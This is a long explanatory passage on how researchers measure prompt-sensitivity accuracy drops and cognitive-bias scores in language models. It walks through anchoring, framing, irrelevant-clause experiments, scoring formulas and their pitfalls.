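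Even with a sound scoring method, accuracy can drop because a model gives no answer. When Długosz and colleagues asked Meta-Llama-3-8B to lay out its solutions under fixed headings, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 16%, and many of its answers were empty. They interpret this as interference between following an unfamiliar format and solving the problem. An empty answer fails the user, but it is little evidence that the model can't do the arithmetic. Reporting empty answers separately from wrong ones would avoid confusing the two.

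### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that models' sensitivity to wording comes mostly from how their answers are scored. Their results support this for average accuracy, but not entirely for individual questions.

To check the judge, people marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% were this consistent. Gemma-2 answered the other 24 questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The average stays steady because answers that change from right to wrong are balanced by others that change from wrong to right.

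The 52% doesn't mean that a typical rewording changes half the answers, because twelve templates give each question many chances to produce a different result. If each template independently had a 5% chance of departing from the usual result, 0.95¹², or about 54%, of questions would have the same result on all twelve. A model that guesses between options will also be right some of the time. But a user who asks one hard question in one wording can't rely on the stability of the average.

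### Starting only from solved items

Many experiments use only prompts that the model solved in their original form. This selection can produce an accuracy drop even when the rewrite has no effect, though it seems sensible because a rewrite can't break an answer that was already wrong.

Suppose a model samples its tokens at random and has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 items. On the first run it solves about 80, and the researcher keeps those. On a second run with the same prompts, it solves about 80% of the 80, or 64. Accuracy on the kept items has fallen from 100% to 80% without any rewrite. The model would also solve about 16 of the 20 discarded items, but the researcher doesn't count those.

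Real items differ in difficulty. An item with probability *p* of success has probability *p* of being kept, and then probability *p* of succeeding again, so

expected accuracy on the second run = average of p² / average of p

If half the items have a success rate of 100% and half have 60%, the first run again solves 80% of them. The second run solves 0.68 / 0.80 = 85% of the items kept, an apparent drop of 15 points from 100%. The drop disappears only if the model always solves some items and never solves the rest.

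The simplest way to avoid overstating an accuracy drop is to keep every item, including those the model first got wrong, and count both losses and gains. If a researcher has good reason to use only solved items, a fresh run of the original prompts gives a fair baseline. Under greedy decoding, however, the second run is identical to the first, so it can't show which items the model solved only because the wording happened to suit it. Almost any rewording could make the model fail those items, so the baseline should be its accuracy on a neutral paraphrase.

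This weakens one part of Mirzadeh and colleagues' reply to their critics. Failures on renamed versions of solved problems show inconsistency, but on their own they don't show that renaming does more harm than good. The attribute-substitution experiment also started from solved problems, but selecting them can't plausibly explain its drop in accuracy. Codex followed the misleading names far too regularly for these problems to be borderline cases.

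Researchers can also select the rewrites by reporting only the worst or best of many wordings. *The Wording Effect* describes a method that keeps every valid rewording and reports the worst and best accuracy alongside the published score. Readers can then see whether the published score was typical or unusually high.

Single examples are the most heavily selected evidence. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) generated nine rewordings of each of 11,469 questions. In one pair they use as an illustration, the original asks in which "city" the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewording asks at which "geographical location". The model answered only the original correctly. But the rewording no longer asks for a city, so the wrong answer may be due more to the change in the task than to a weakness in the model.

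### Finding the part that does the damage

The irrelevant-clause test in *GSM-Symbolic* is much harder to explain away, and the re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues doesn't cover it. Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

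Phi-3-mini solved 80.7% of the ordinary variants and 18.0% of those with an irrelevant clause. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. These drops are too large to be chance, and faulty scoring doesn't look like the cause either, because the models' published solutions contain real mistakes. For example, one problem gave the current prices of some school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and gave a total of $261.90 instead of $291.

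Showing the models how to solve the problem didn't reliably help. In one test, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Several models' accuracy stayed about the same, though some weaker models improved considerably.

An irrelevant clause makes the problem longer, adds a number and suggests an operation that isn't needed. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) separated these effects. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their irrelevant-clause problems, so Qu and Gomes made new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that didn't affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract.

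They then wrote two kinds of filler to go in the same place. One kind used the same numbers as the irrelevant clause, but in a description that didn't suggest a calculation. They added phrases such as "as noted" to make it as long as the irrelevant clause. The other kind used words such as "some" instead of digits. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition lowered accuracy when the models reasoned step by step.

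| Added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with the same digits | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Irrelevant clause | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| A clause that requires one more step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

Extra length barely lowers accuracy. An extra number lowers it somewhat, even in a neutral sentence, but most of the drop comes from what the irrelevant clause suggests. For Llama-3.3-70B, that clause lowers accuracy by 11.9 points more than filler with the same digits, about 70% of the total drop. The share is about 75% for Gemma-2-9B and 87% for Qwen-2.5-14B.

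The bottom row helps rule out difficulty as the explanation. These problems are harder because they contain an extra condition that the model must use, yet all three models did far better on them than on problems with an extra clause they only had to ignore.

The wrong answers also contain signs of how the model failed. If the clause misleads the model into an unnecessary calculation, the number that appears only in that clause should turn up in its working. Qu and Gomes found that number in 720 of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong solutions. The model solved 78% of the 5,000 problems correctly, which leaves about 1,100 wrong solutions, so roughly two-thirds of them show the predicted error.

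The sizes of these drops apply only to clauses like the ones tested. Qu and Gomes rejected clauses that were too easy to ignore, so an irrelevant sentence taken at random from a real document would probably lower accuracy less. The comparison with filler is still a fair test of the cause, because each filler sentence matches a particular clause.

Qu and Gomes also examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, inside Llama-3.3-70B. In the layers where the model appears to select which operations to use, they found 134 heads that attend to the irrelevant clause and reduce its influence on the model's answer. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, which supports the view that the clause leads the model to plan the wrong calculation. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads in other layers corrected 19%, so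 perhaps a fifth of the failures were borderline and almost any disturbance could have reversed them.

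## How is a cognitive bias measured in a language model?

Many questions that reveal a cognitive bias, such as the disease problem, have no correct answer. To measure a bias, a researcher therefore gives a model two matched versions of a prompt, a control and a treatment, and checks whether the model's answers shift in the direction expected from the bias. Jones and Steinhardt did this in a smaller part of their paper by adapting two human studies for GPT-3, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI developed Codex.

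### Anchors for GPT-3

The anchoring experiment follows a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, in which students estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. Students tended to guess too low if they first received a low number and too high if they first received a high one.

Jones and Steinhardt used 14 of the 15 original questions, leaving out the one about the number of bars in Berkeley because they couldn't find a reliable answer. They looked up the other answers, then made a low and a high anchor for each by subtracting and adding 20% or 50%. The table shows the 50% anchors.

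| Quantity | Answer used | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Mississippi (miles) | 2,350 | 1,175 | 3,525 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 29,032 | 14,516 | 43,548 |
| Meat the average American eats in a year (pounds) | 144 | 72 | 216 |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York (miles) | 2,569 | 1,284 | 3,854 |
| Height of the tallest redwood (feet) | 380 | 190 | 570 |
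| Members of the United Nations | 193 | 96 | 290 |
| Female professors at Berkeley | 256 | 128 | 384 |
| Population of Chicago (millions) | 2.7 | 1 | 4 |
| Year of the telephone's invention | 1876 | 938 | 2814 |
| Babies born per day in the United States | 10,267 | 5,134 | 15,400 |
| Top speed of a house cat (miles per hour) | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Gas the average American uses in a month (gallons) | 656 | 328 | 984 |
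| State colleges and universities in California | 23 | 12 | 34 |
| Lincoln's number in the list of presidents | 16 | 8 | 24 |

In the control, the prompt to GPT-3 contained only the question. In the treatment, the prompt began with a sentence containing the anchor, such as "The length of the Mississippi river (in miles) is greater than 1000." The researchers checked how the estimate changed. Each column below covers 28 comparisons, one for each question-anchor pair.

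| What happened to the estimate | Anchors 20% from the true answer (% of outputs) | Anchors 50% from the true answer (% of outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the anchor | 28.6 | 42.9 |
| Moved away from the anchor | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Stayed the same | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Became gibberish | 50.0 | 32.1 |

Overall, 41% of the outputs were unusable. Of the 26 estimates that moved, 20 moved towards the anchor and 6 moved away. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that 1% suggests, because all the comparisons came from the same 14 questions.

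It is also unclear how closely GPT-3's behavior resembles human anchoring. When GPT-3 changed its estimate, the new one was identical to the anchor 67% of the time. Jones and Steinhardt note that other estimates often fell between the original and the anchor, as people's do. Still, so many exact matches look much like the copying in the code experiments.

The prompts also presented the anchor as a fact. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects saw their number come from a wheel of fortune, so they had no good reason to use it, but GPT-3 received information that was usually true. If its first estimate was 800 miles and the prompt then gave the river's length as more than 1,000 miles, raising the estimate was correct but would still count as a shift towards the anchor.

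A few of the questions are odd. The high anchor for the telephone is a year in the distant future, and 656 gallons is probably a yearly figure, since an ordinary car could travel more than 15,000 miles on it. Such errors would distort a measurement of accuracy, but they matter less here because the comparison is with GPT-3's own estimate.

### The disease problem in 704 versions

To measure the framing effect, Jones and Steinhardt gave the disease problem to a slightly different version of GPT-3. They used eight population sizes, from 60 to 6,000, and eleven probabilities of saving everyone, from 1/6 to 5/6. Each combination appeared in both wordings, with the risky option labelled A or B and placed first or second, which makes 8 × 11 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 704 prompts. The prompts said that "exactly" 200 people would be saved, which leaves no reason to read the number as a minimum. Mandel had objected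 that the number in the original experiment could be read that way.

Varying the labels and positions prevents a preference for one label or position from looking like a framing effect. A model that always answered "A" would choose the risky option in half the prompts under each wording, so the measured framing effect would be zero.

| Probability of saving everyone | Risky choice, "saved" wording (%) | Risky choice, "die" wording (%) | Difference (points) |
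|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 11.3 | 60.0 | 48.7 |
| 1/2 | 21.9 | 46.9 | 25.0 |
| Above 1/2 | 84.4 | 93.8 | 9.4 |
| All GPT-3 prompts | 45.4 | 74.1 | 28.7 |
| People, in the 1981 study (1/3) | 28 | 78 | 50 |

The last column is a simple kind of bias score:

Bias score = share choosing the target option in the treatment − share choosing it in the control

The target option is the one that a biased model should choose more often. Here it is the risky option, and the "saved" wording is the control.

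The first row matches the human study most closely, since that study used only a probability of 1/3. GPT-3 scores 48.7 points there, almost the same as the human score of 50. The score shrinks at higher probabilities partly because GPT-3 already chose the risky option 84.4% of the time under the "saved" wording, which left room for a rise of only 15.6 points. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people would also take the gamble more often when it was likely to succeed. They suggest using models to find human experiments worth running, which seems sensible if researchers then run those experiments.

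### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, made such comparisons on a much larger scale. They started from a list of 188 human biases and ranked them by how many management publications mentioned each one. They took the top 30, skipping a few that duplicated others or that they couldn't test in a language model, such as the placebo effect.

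Each bias has a control template and a treatment template. For anchoring, the control template describes a manager who must decide how much of some resource to allocate, choosing from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The treatment template adds one question before the decision. In one example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets a budget for promoting a new service on social media, and the added question is "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

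A program chose the anchor of 87, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the details of the situation. Where both templates had the same gap, the software put the same text in both, so the two prompts differed only in the added question.

To vary the situations, the researchers had GPT-4o generate eight management jobs in each of 25 industries and a decision for each job, giving 200 scenarios. They created five tests for each of the 30 biases in each scenario, or 30,000 tests in total. They read 300 of these and found three with flaws that might affect the result. They had also instructed GPT-4o to keep numbers out of the anchoring situations, since a stray number could act as a second anchor, and an automatic check showed that it followed this instruction in 98.4% of cases.

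The 20 models ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o itself. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each model answered the control and treatment prompts separately and could reason before choosing. The researchers reversed the order of the options in half the tests.

Some tests swap two elements instead of adding one. In the test for status-quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, the model chooses between two options. The first option is the current arrangement in the control, and the second is in the treatment. A model with the bias prefers the current arrangement both times, so its choice changes from the first option to the second.

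### Turning two answers into a score

Malberg and colleagues use one formula for all 30 biases:

Score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control and a₂ the answer to the treatment. The reference points y₁ and y₂ are values from which to measure the answers, and k is either 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. The score always lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias. In most tests the reference points are zero, which gives a simpler formula:

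Score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

For anchoring, the paper's appendix specifies the percentage scale and the comparison between answers with and without an anchor, but not the values of y and k. A natural choice is to set both reference points to the anchor and k to 1. The score is then positive if the answer given with the anchor is closer to the anchor than the answer given without it.

Suppose the anchor is 87 and a model allocates 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment. Its answers are 37 and 17 points from the anchor, so the score is (37 − 17) / 37 ≈ 0.54. If it allocated 50% both times, the score would be 0. If it allocated 50% in the control and 30% in the treatment, its treatment answer would be 57 points from the anchor, and the score would be (37 − 57) / 57 ≈ −0.35.

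The size of the score depends heavily on the reference points. With the simpler formula and k set to −1, the same move from 50% to 70% scores only 20 / 70 ≈ 0.29. So a bias that scores 0.5 doesn't necessarily have a stronger effect than one that scores 0.3.

Dividing by the larger distance also exaggerates small changes near the anchor. A model that moves one step on the scale, from 80% to 90%, goes from 7 points below the anchor to 3 points above it and scores 0.57. A model that moves two steps, from 50% to 70%, scores slightly less.

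The average anchoring score was 0.39, and 19 of the 20 models had positive scores. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest, at 0.67. These results are good evidence that the added question affects the answer, but less clear evidence of irrationality. The prompt does not include any indication that the number is arbitrary, and a manager who is asked about spending more than 87% might reasonably infer that a large budget is normal.

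The highest average score, 0.54, was for information bias, the habit of seeking information that could not change a decision. In the control, the model rates its confidence in a plan. In the treatment, it rates its need for more information. High ratings on both count as bias, but a careful manager could be confident in a plan and still want to know more. In the medical study behind this measure, people requested tests that could not affect how the patient was treated, so the requests were irrational. The simplified version does not specify that the extra information could not change the decision, so its high scores may partly reflect ordinary caution.

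Most of the biases had positive average scores. The clearest exceptions were status-quo bias and the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. On these tests the models tended to do the opposite of what people do. For investments, they may have learned the common advice against holding on to investments that lose value.

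### Why random answers can look biased

Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that chose its answers at random. Its average score was about zero. The program is as likely to answer 50% and then 70% as 70% and then 50%. These two pairs have scores of equal size and opposite sign, so the scores cancel out over many tests.

The researchers also averaged the absolute values of the scores to measure how far a model's answers shifted in either direction. Positive and negative scores can't cancel out in this absolute score. With eleven options, there are 121 equally likely pairs of random answers. Under the simpler formula, the absolute values of their scores add up to 65, so the average is 65 / 121 ≈ 0.54. In the experiment, the random answerer's absolute score over all 30 biases was also 0.54.

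The language models' absolute scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. The random answerer would therefore rank as the most biased, although it has no bias in any direction. An absolute score reflects both bias and inconsistency, so it is hard to interpret without the signed scores.

The smallest Llama model had one of the lowest absolute bias scores, 0.32, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of its tests. Its low score is therefore no sign of good judgement.

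### How size and training affect the scores

Malberg and colleagues saw no clear link between the models' absolute scores and either their size or their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. But a larger model could be more consistent and also lean further towards the human bias, and these changes could cancel out in an absolute score.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models and found that larger ones tended to be less biased. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. They made 25 variants of each scenario and wrote every variant at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. Because they ran some models at several levels of randomness, they collected about 2.9 million responses in total.

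They classified each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated. A model's susceptibility is the share of its answers that were biased, and average susceptibility ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%. The exception was overattribution, the habit of explaining someone's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances, which rose by up to 8.8%.

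The paper is unclear about how much increasing model size reduces bias. Its abstract says that having more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but its introduction says that size reduces bias by up to 39.5%, which describes the amount of the reduction rather than how often it occurs.

Knipper and colleagues also don't subtract a baseline from susceptibility, which would be the rate at which a model gives the "biased" answer without the element that is supposed to cause the bias. A model that picked randomly between a biased and an unbiased answer would therefore have a susceptibility of 50%, whereas its signed score in Malberg and colleagues' tests would be zero.

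This might explain why the two studies disagree about the effect of model size. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the prompt mentions 130,000 travellers on Florida's interstates before a question about the state's population. They treat an answer in the hundreds of thousands as anchored, because the population is over 20 million. A larger model is more likely to have learned the population, so it could appear less biased just because it has learned more facts. Such knowledge helps less with a question such as how much an invented company should spend on advertising.

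Some of the standards are also debatable. In one example of representativeness bias, one person wears overalls and another wears a shirt and dress trousers, and the model has to say which is the therapist and which is the electrician. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the smartly dressed person as the therapist as biased, because they consider both people equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are some evidence of a person's job. Representativeness had one of the highest error rates of the biases tested, and some of the answers counted as errors may have been sensible guesses.

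The framing example has a much clearer standard for what counts as a mistake. One of two equally qualified surgeons has an 11% mortality rate, and the other has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second is a mistake because the first has an 89% success rate.

Bias scores can also help show which stage of training a bias comes from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in fine-tuning it then learns from examples how to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky measured more than 30 biases in language models. They repeated fine-tuning with different random seeds to see how much the scores varied by chance, and swapped the fine-tuning data between pretrained models.

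Chance made some difference, but models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. This is compatible with Itzhak's earlier finding that fine-tuning on instructions can amplify some of them, because fine-tuning may strengthen a tendency the model already has.

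### When the "correct" answer is the control answer

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It defines cognitive bias in a language model as a systematic, reproducible departure from correct answers in tasks where the correct answer can be computed. The paper tests three models on four existing datasets, each covering a different family of bias.

| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
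|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Average shift from control to treatment (points) | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing | Choices that depend on the order of presentation (%) | 30.0 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| Social | Correct answers to ambiguous questions (%) | 90.6 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| Response | Choices of the first option (%) | 79.0 | 77.1 | 77.6 |

The definition fits tests of social bias. Their questions describe people of different backgrounds but don't give enough information to answer, so "Cannot be determined" is correct and choosing a stereotyped answer is an error.

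Scoring against a correct answer doesn't suit the judgement family, which uses Malberg and colleagues' tests. No one can compute, for example, the correct share of an invented company's budget to spend on social media. Huang and colleagues instead define accuracy in this family as agreement with the model's own answer to the control. Measuring consistency this way is reasonable, but the control answer isn't correct just because the model gave it without an anchor.

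This scoring choice affects one of the paper's main findings, that instructions intended to reduce bias instead lowered accuracy on judgement tasks by 4.4 percentage points. The drop means that answers agreed with the control less often. If an instruction led a model to a better answer than it gave in the control, that answer would still count as a failure.

A small average shift in the table also doesn't show that the bias is small, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model allocates 50% without an anchor, 70% with an anchor of 87 and 30% with an anchor of 13. The average shift is zero, even though each anchor moved the answer by 20 percentage points. With the anchor as the reference point, Malberg and colleagues' formula would give 0.54 in both cases.

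For the response family, the researchers compared how often models chose the first option with the 36.8% expected by chance. At 77% to 79%, all three models clearly favoured it. But the researchers also convert this rate into a measure called position independence:

Position independence = 1 − 2 × |share choosing the first option − 0.5|

A score of 1 is supposed to mean that position has no effect, which is true when every question has two options. Some of these questions have more, so a model choosing at random would pick the first option 36.8% of the time and score only about 0.74. A model that picked the first option half the time would score 1 even though it favours that option.

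Order bias in the information-processing family also needs a baseline. If a model chose randomly between two items, then chose randomly again after they were swapped, its two choices would disagree half the time. Llama's 56% is close to that level, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether Llama favors one position or is choosing randomly.

### Looking beneath the chosen answer

All these scores depend on which option a model chooses, so they can miss effects too small to change that choice. Suppose a model gives the 50% option a probability of 0.6 and the 70% option a probability of 0.3, and an anchor changes these to 0.5 and 0.4. Under greedy decoding, the model would choose 50% both times and score zero. Malberg and colleagues suggest using the options' probabilities for a finer measurement.

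Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured anchoring and found that anchors shift the whole distribution of probabilities over possible answers. To estimate how much of the shift was due to the anchor, he divided the prompt into parts and calculated a Shapley value for each. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the result from adding it to every possible combination of the other parts. This method assigns the anchor a share of the effect even when the anchor's influence depends on the rest of the prompt.

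Huang and colleagues looked for biases in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a prompt encouraged a bias. Their first probe was over 99% accurate, but they found that it was mostly detecting an extra instruction that only the unbiased prompts contained.

They then gave both prompts guidance of the same form. For judgement tasks, one version said that earlier examples often reliably indicate future performance, and the other said that they do not reliably predict it. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy. This design removes the original flaw, but a probe could still succeed by recognising which advice the prompt contained, even if the advice had no effect on the model's answer.

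A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the answers change. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activations as it ran. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. However, random changes also reduced the share, and the calculated ones did only 1.6% better. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations in general, not from removing a representation of the bias.

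## How does an accuracy drop differ from a bias score?

An accuracy drop counts the answers that become wrong after a rewrite. A bias score measures how far answers move in a direction the researcher chose beforehand, whether or not they become wrong. The same pair of prompts can yield both numbers, so they are easy to confuse.

| | Accuracy drop | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | An answer key | The model's answer to the control, and a norm for how the two answers should relate |
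| Does direction matter? | No. An answer that is too high and one that is too low are both wrong. | Yes. Movements in opposite directions cancel out. |
| Must an answer be wrong? | Yes | No |
| Do human data matter? | Only as a source of ideas for rewrites | Yes. They supply the predicted direction and an effect size for comparison. |
| Possible conclusion | This rewrite makes the model less reliable at this task. | The added element pushes answers a particular way. Calling that irrational takes a further argument. |

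The norm is often that the two answers should be the same, but it can also be a law of probability. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes an invented man called Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he sees. The models estimated how likely it was that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Nobody can look up the right figure, but this probability can't be higher than the probability that he drives a long-haul truck. A model that gives 5% for the combination and 2% for the truck alone has made an error, known as the conjunction fallacy, whatever the true figures are.

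Cognitive bias in this sense is different from social stereotyping. Talboy and Fuller (2023) make this distinction in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, contrasting flaws in judgement with discrimination by characteristics such as sex and ethnicity.

### One without the other

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 numerical questions correctly, but only 78 when the same questions contain typos. If six of the twelve new wrong answers are too high and six are too low, by similar amounts, accuracy drops by 12 points while the average answer stays about the same. The typos have made the model less accurate without biasing its answers in either direction.

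An anchor can do the reverse by pulling a poor estimate towards the truth. Suppose a model estimates the length of the Mississippi at 3,000 miles, but lowers its estimate to 2,400 when a new prompt first asks whether the river is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles. Jones and Steinhardt used 2,350 miles as the true length, so the error has shrunk from 650 miles to 50. Yet the estimate has moved 600 of the 1,000 miles towards the anchor, which gives a score of 0.6 on Malberg and colleagues' scale when distances are measured from the anchor. With an anchor of 4,000 miles, the same pull would have raised the estimate to 3,600, making it much less accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on where the anchor lies as well as on how strongly the model follows it.

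Other questions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't drop on them. In the disease problem, for example, neither programme is the correct choice, but GPT-3 still chose the gamble 28.7 percentage points more often when the prompt described deaths.

Experiments have also found anchoring effects without a drop in accuracy. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports a test in which models had limited means of checking a claim. Without an anchor, they were right 32.5% of the time and rated their confidence at 45.5 on average. When they saw a wrong answer first, accuracy barely changed, at 34.0%, but confidence rose by 23.6 points. The confidence result is exploratory, but it shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of anchoring when most answers are already wrong, because a wrong answer that moves to a wrong anchor is still scored as wrong.

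More knowledge doesn't reliably protect a model from anchoring either. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that an anchor can sway a model that is right but unsure, and fail to sway one that is confident but wrong.

### Where the failure signature stands

A failure signature, such as a copied line, resembles both measures. Like a bias score, it has a direction, because the researcher predicts a particular change in the output. But it doesn't need a human counterpart. The experiments on code also look for it in tasks with correct answers, so a researcher can check whether the outputs that contain it are wrong.

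The signature can differ between two prompts even when accuracy is nearly the same. When a misleading function name was in the comment, Codex followed it in 80.0% of its outputs, and accuracy was 4.4%. When Jones and Steinhardt put the name above the description instead, accuracy was 4.6%, but Codex followed the name in only 51.7% of its outputs and made other errors in 43.7%.

A signature can also become rarer while the answers get worse. In one of Jhang's experiments, models had to work out a probability from percentages in the prompt. When they answered on a scale shorter than 0 to 100, they repeated one of those percentages much less often, but their answers were further from the correct probability. The shorter scale may have made the percentages harder to repeat, so the drop doesn't show that the models relied on them less.

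### From copying an anchor to having a bias

Someone who wants to go from "the model copies an anchor" to "the model has anchoring bias" needs four premises:

1. The anchor shifts the model's answers systematically.
2. The shift is unreasonable, given what is in the prompt.
3. The effect generalises to other tasks, wordings and anchors.
4. It resembles the human effect in more than name.

The shift was plainly systematic for Codex, and the evidence on numerical estimates suggests the same. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo's study of answer probabilities, found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, though their size varied considerably. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared several biases in seven models, and only anchoring ran in the human direction. The others ran in the opposite direction in every model, except for availability in one. A measure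 that ignored direction would have counted these reversed effects as human-like biases. However, the anchoring result rests on only five test items, so it is stronger evidence that the direction is consistent across models than across questions.

The hardest premise to establish is that the behavior is unreasonable. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad treats a cognitive bias as a departure from a genuine norm of reasoning. Many philosophers doubt that norms apply to language models at all, so he instead counts a model's answer as biased if the same answer would be biased in a person. Relying on an anchor isn't by itself a bias under this standard. People will pay more for a house with a higher listing price, which is reasonable because listing prices carry information about value. Giving the anchor more weight than it deserves would be a mistake.

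Thorstad makes three objections to calling the Codex result anchoring bias. First, Jones and Steinhardt describe models as adjusting their solutions away from an anchor, but they have no evidence about how the models reached their answers. Second, the anchor functions were relevant to the task because they contained the beginning of a correct solution, so Jones and Steinhardt would need to show that Codex relied on them too much. Third, Codex was trained mostly on code that wasn't written to mislead it, so it was reasonable for Codex to treat the code in a prompt as helpful.

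The first objection counts against the talk of adjustment but not against a claim of bias, because answers can depart from a norm even if nobody knows what produced them. Thorstad then considers the claim of bias separately.

Codex did worse with the anchor than without it, but this accuracy drop doesn't answer the second objection, because Jones and Steinhardt built every anchor function to be wrong. Someone who weighs evidence properly shouldn't expect extra information to make their answers worse, since they could always ignore it, but that principle applies to the situations they normally meet. If repeated code were a good guide in 95% of real files, a programmer who trusted it would do well in general and still fail most of these tests. To show that Codex over-uses repeated code, someone would have to find out how often a repeated opening in real code leads to the same ending.

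The third objection seems weaker, because the comment above each task states what the function should do. A programmer might assume that the earlier code was written in good faith and still notice that it prints its inputs when the task is to return a sorted list. The next step is to give programmers the same prompts. If they rarely make Codex's mistake, it would be poor reasoning in a person, which is the standard Thorstad proposes.

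Even if all three objections are correct, they only mean that we shouldn't call the accuracy drop a "bias". The drop is the same size, and the user still gets broken code.

The choice of norm can reverse a finding. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. In the dataset, 85.2% of the pairs were labeled "no interaction". Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model should choose each category 20% of the time. After training on 25,296 examples, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, so they scored its availability bias at 52 points. But a person who had learned that 85.2% of pairs don't interact, and knew nothing about the next pair, should expect no interaction. If the norm is 85.2% instead of 20%, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" slightly too rarely.

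Jhang's anchoring experiment tests the second premise more directly, by giving the same number two different origins. For each of 50 factual questions, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. In one version, the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. In the other, it came from a "reliable reference source". Jhang then calculated an index for each version:

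Anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. The logarithms (ln) make the index depend on ratios, so a river's length and a cat's speed can go on the same scale. For the Mississippi, the anchors would be about 1,567 and 3,525 miles. A model that answered 2,200 after the low anchor and 2,600 after the high one would have an index of about 0.21.

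A high index with the reliable source makes the answers less accurate, because the source is wrong by design, but it is not a sign of bias. A high index with the random number is much harder to justify. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average index of about 0.95 with random numbers, meaning its answers moved almost as far as the numbers did. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, and also small for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. These low figures are limited evidence, because a model that already knows the answer has good reason to ignore both kinds of anchor. So Jhang dropped the formal anchoring test for GPT-6.1 Sol after a preliminary check for questions whose answers it already knew.

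A bias score measured on one kind of question may not generalise to another. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120b on familiar facts and on quantities he had invented, such as figures for commodities that don't exist. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on the familiar facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities, depending on the other instructions in the prompt. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may have been sensible. Saying that the model uses the number it is given when it knows nothing else describes both results better than saying it has anchoring bias, and also helps predict how it will answer a new question.

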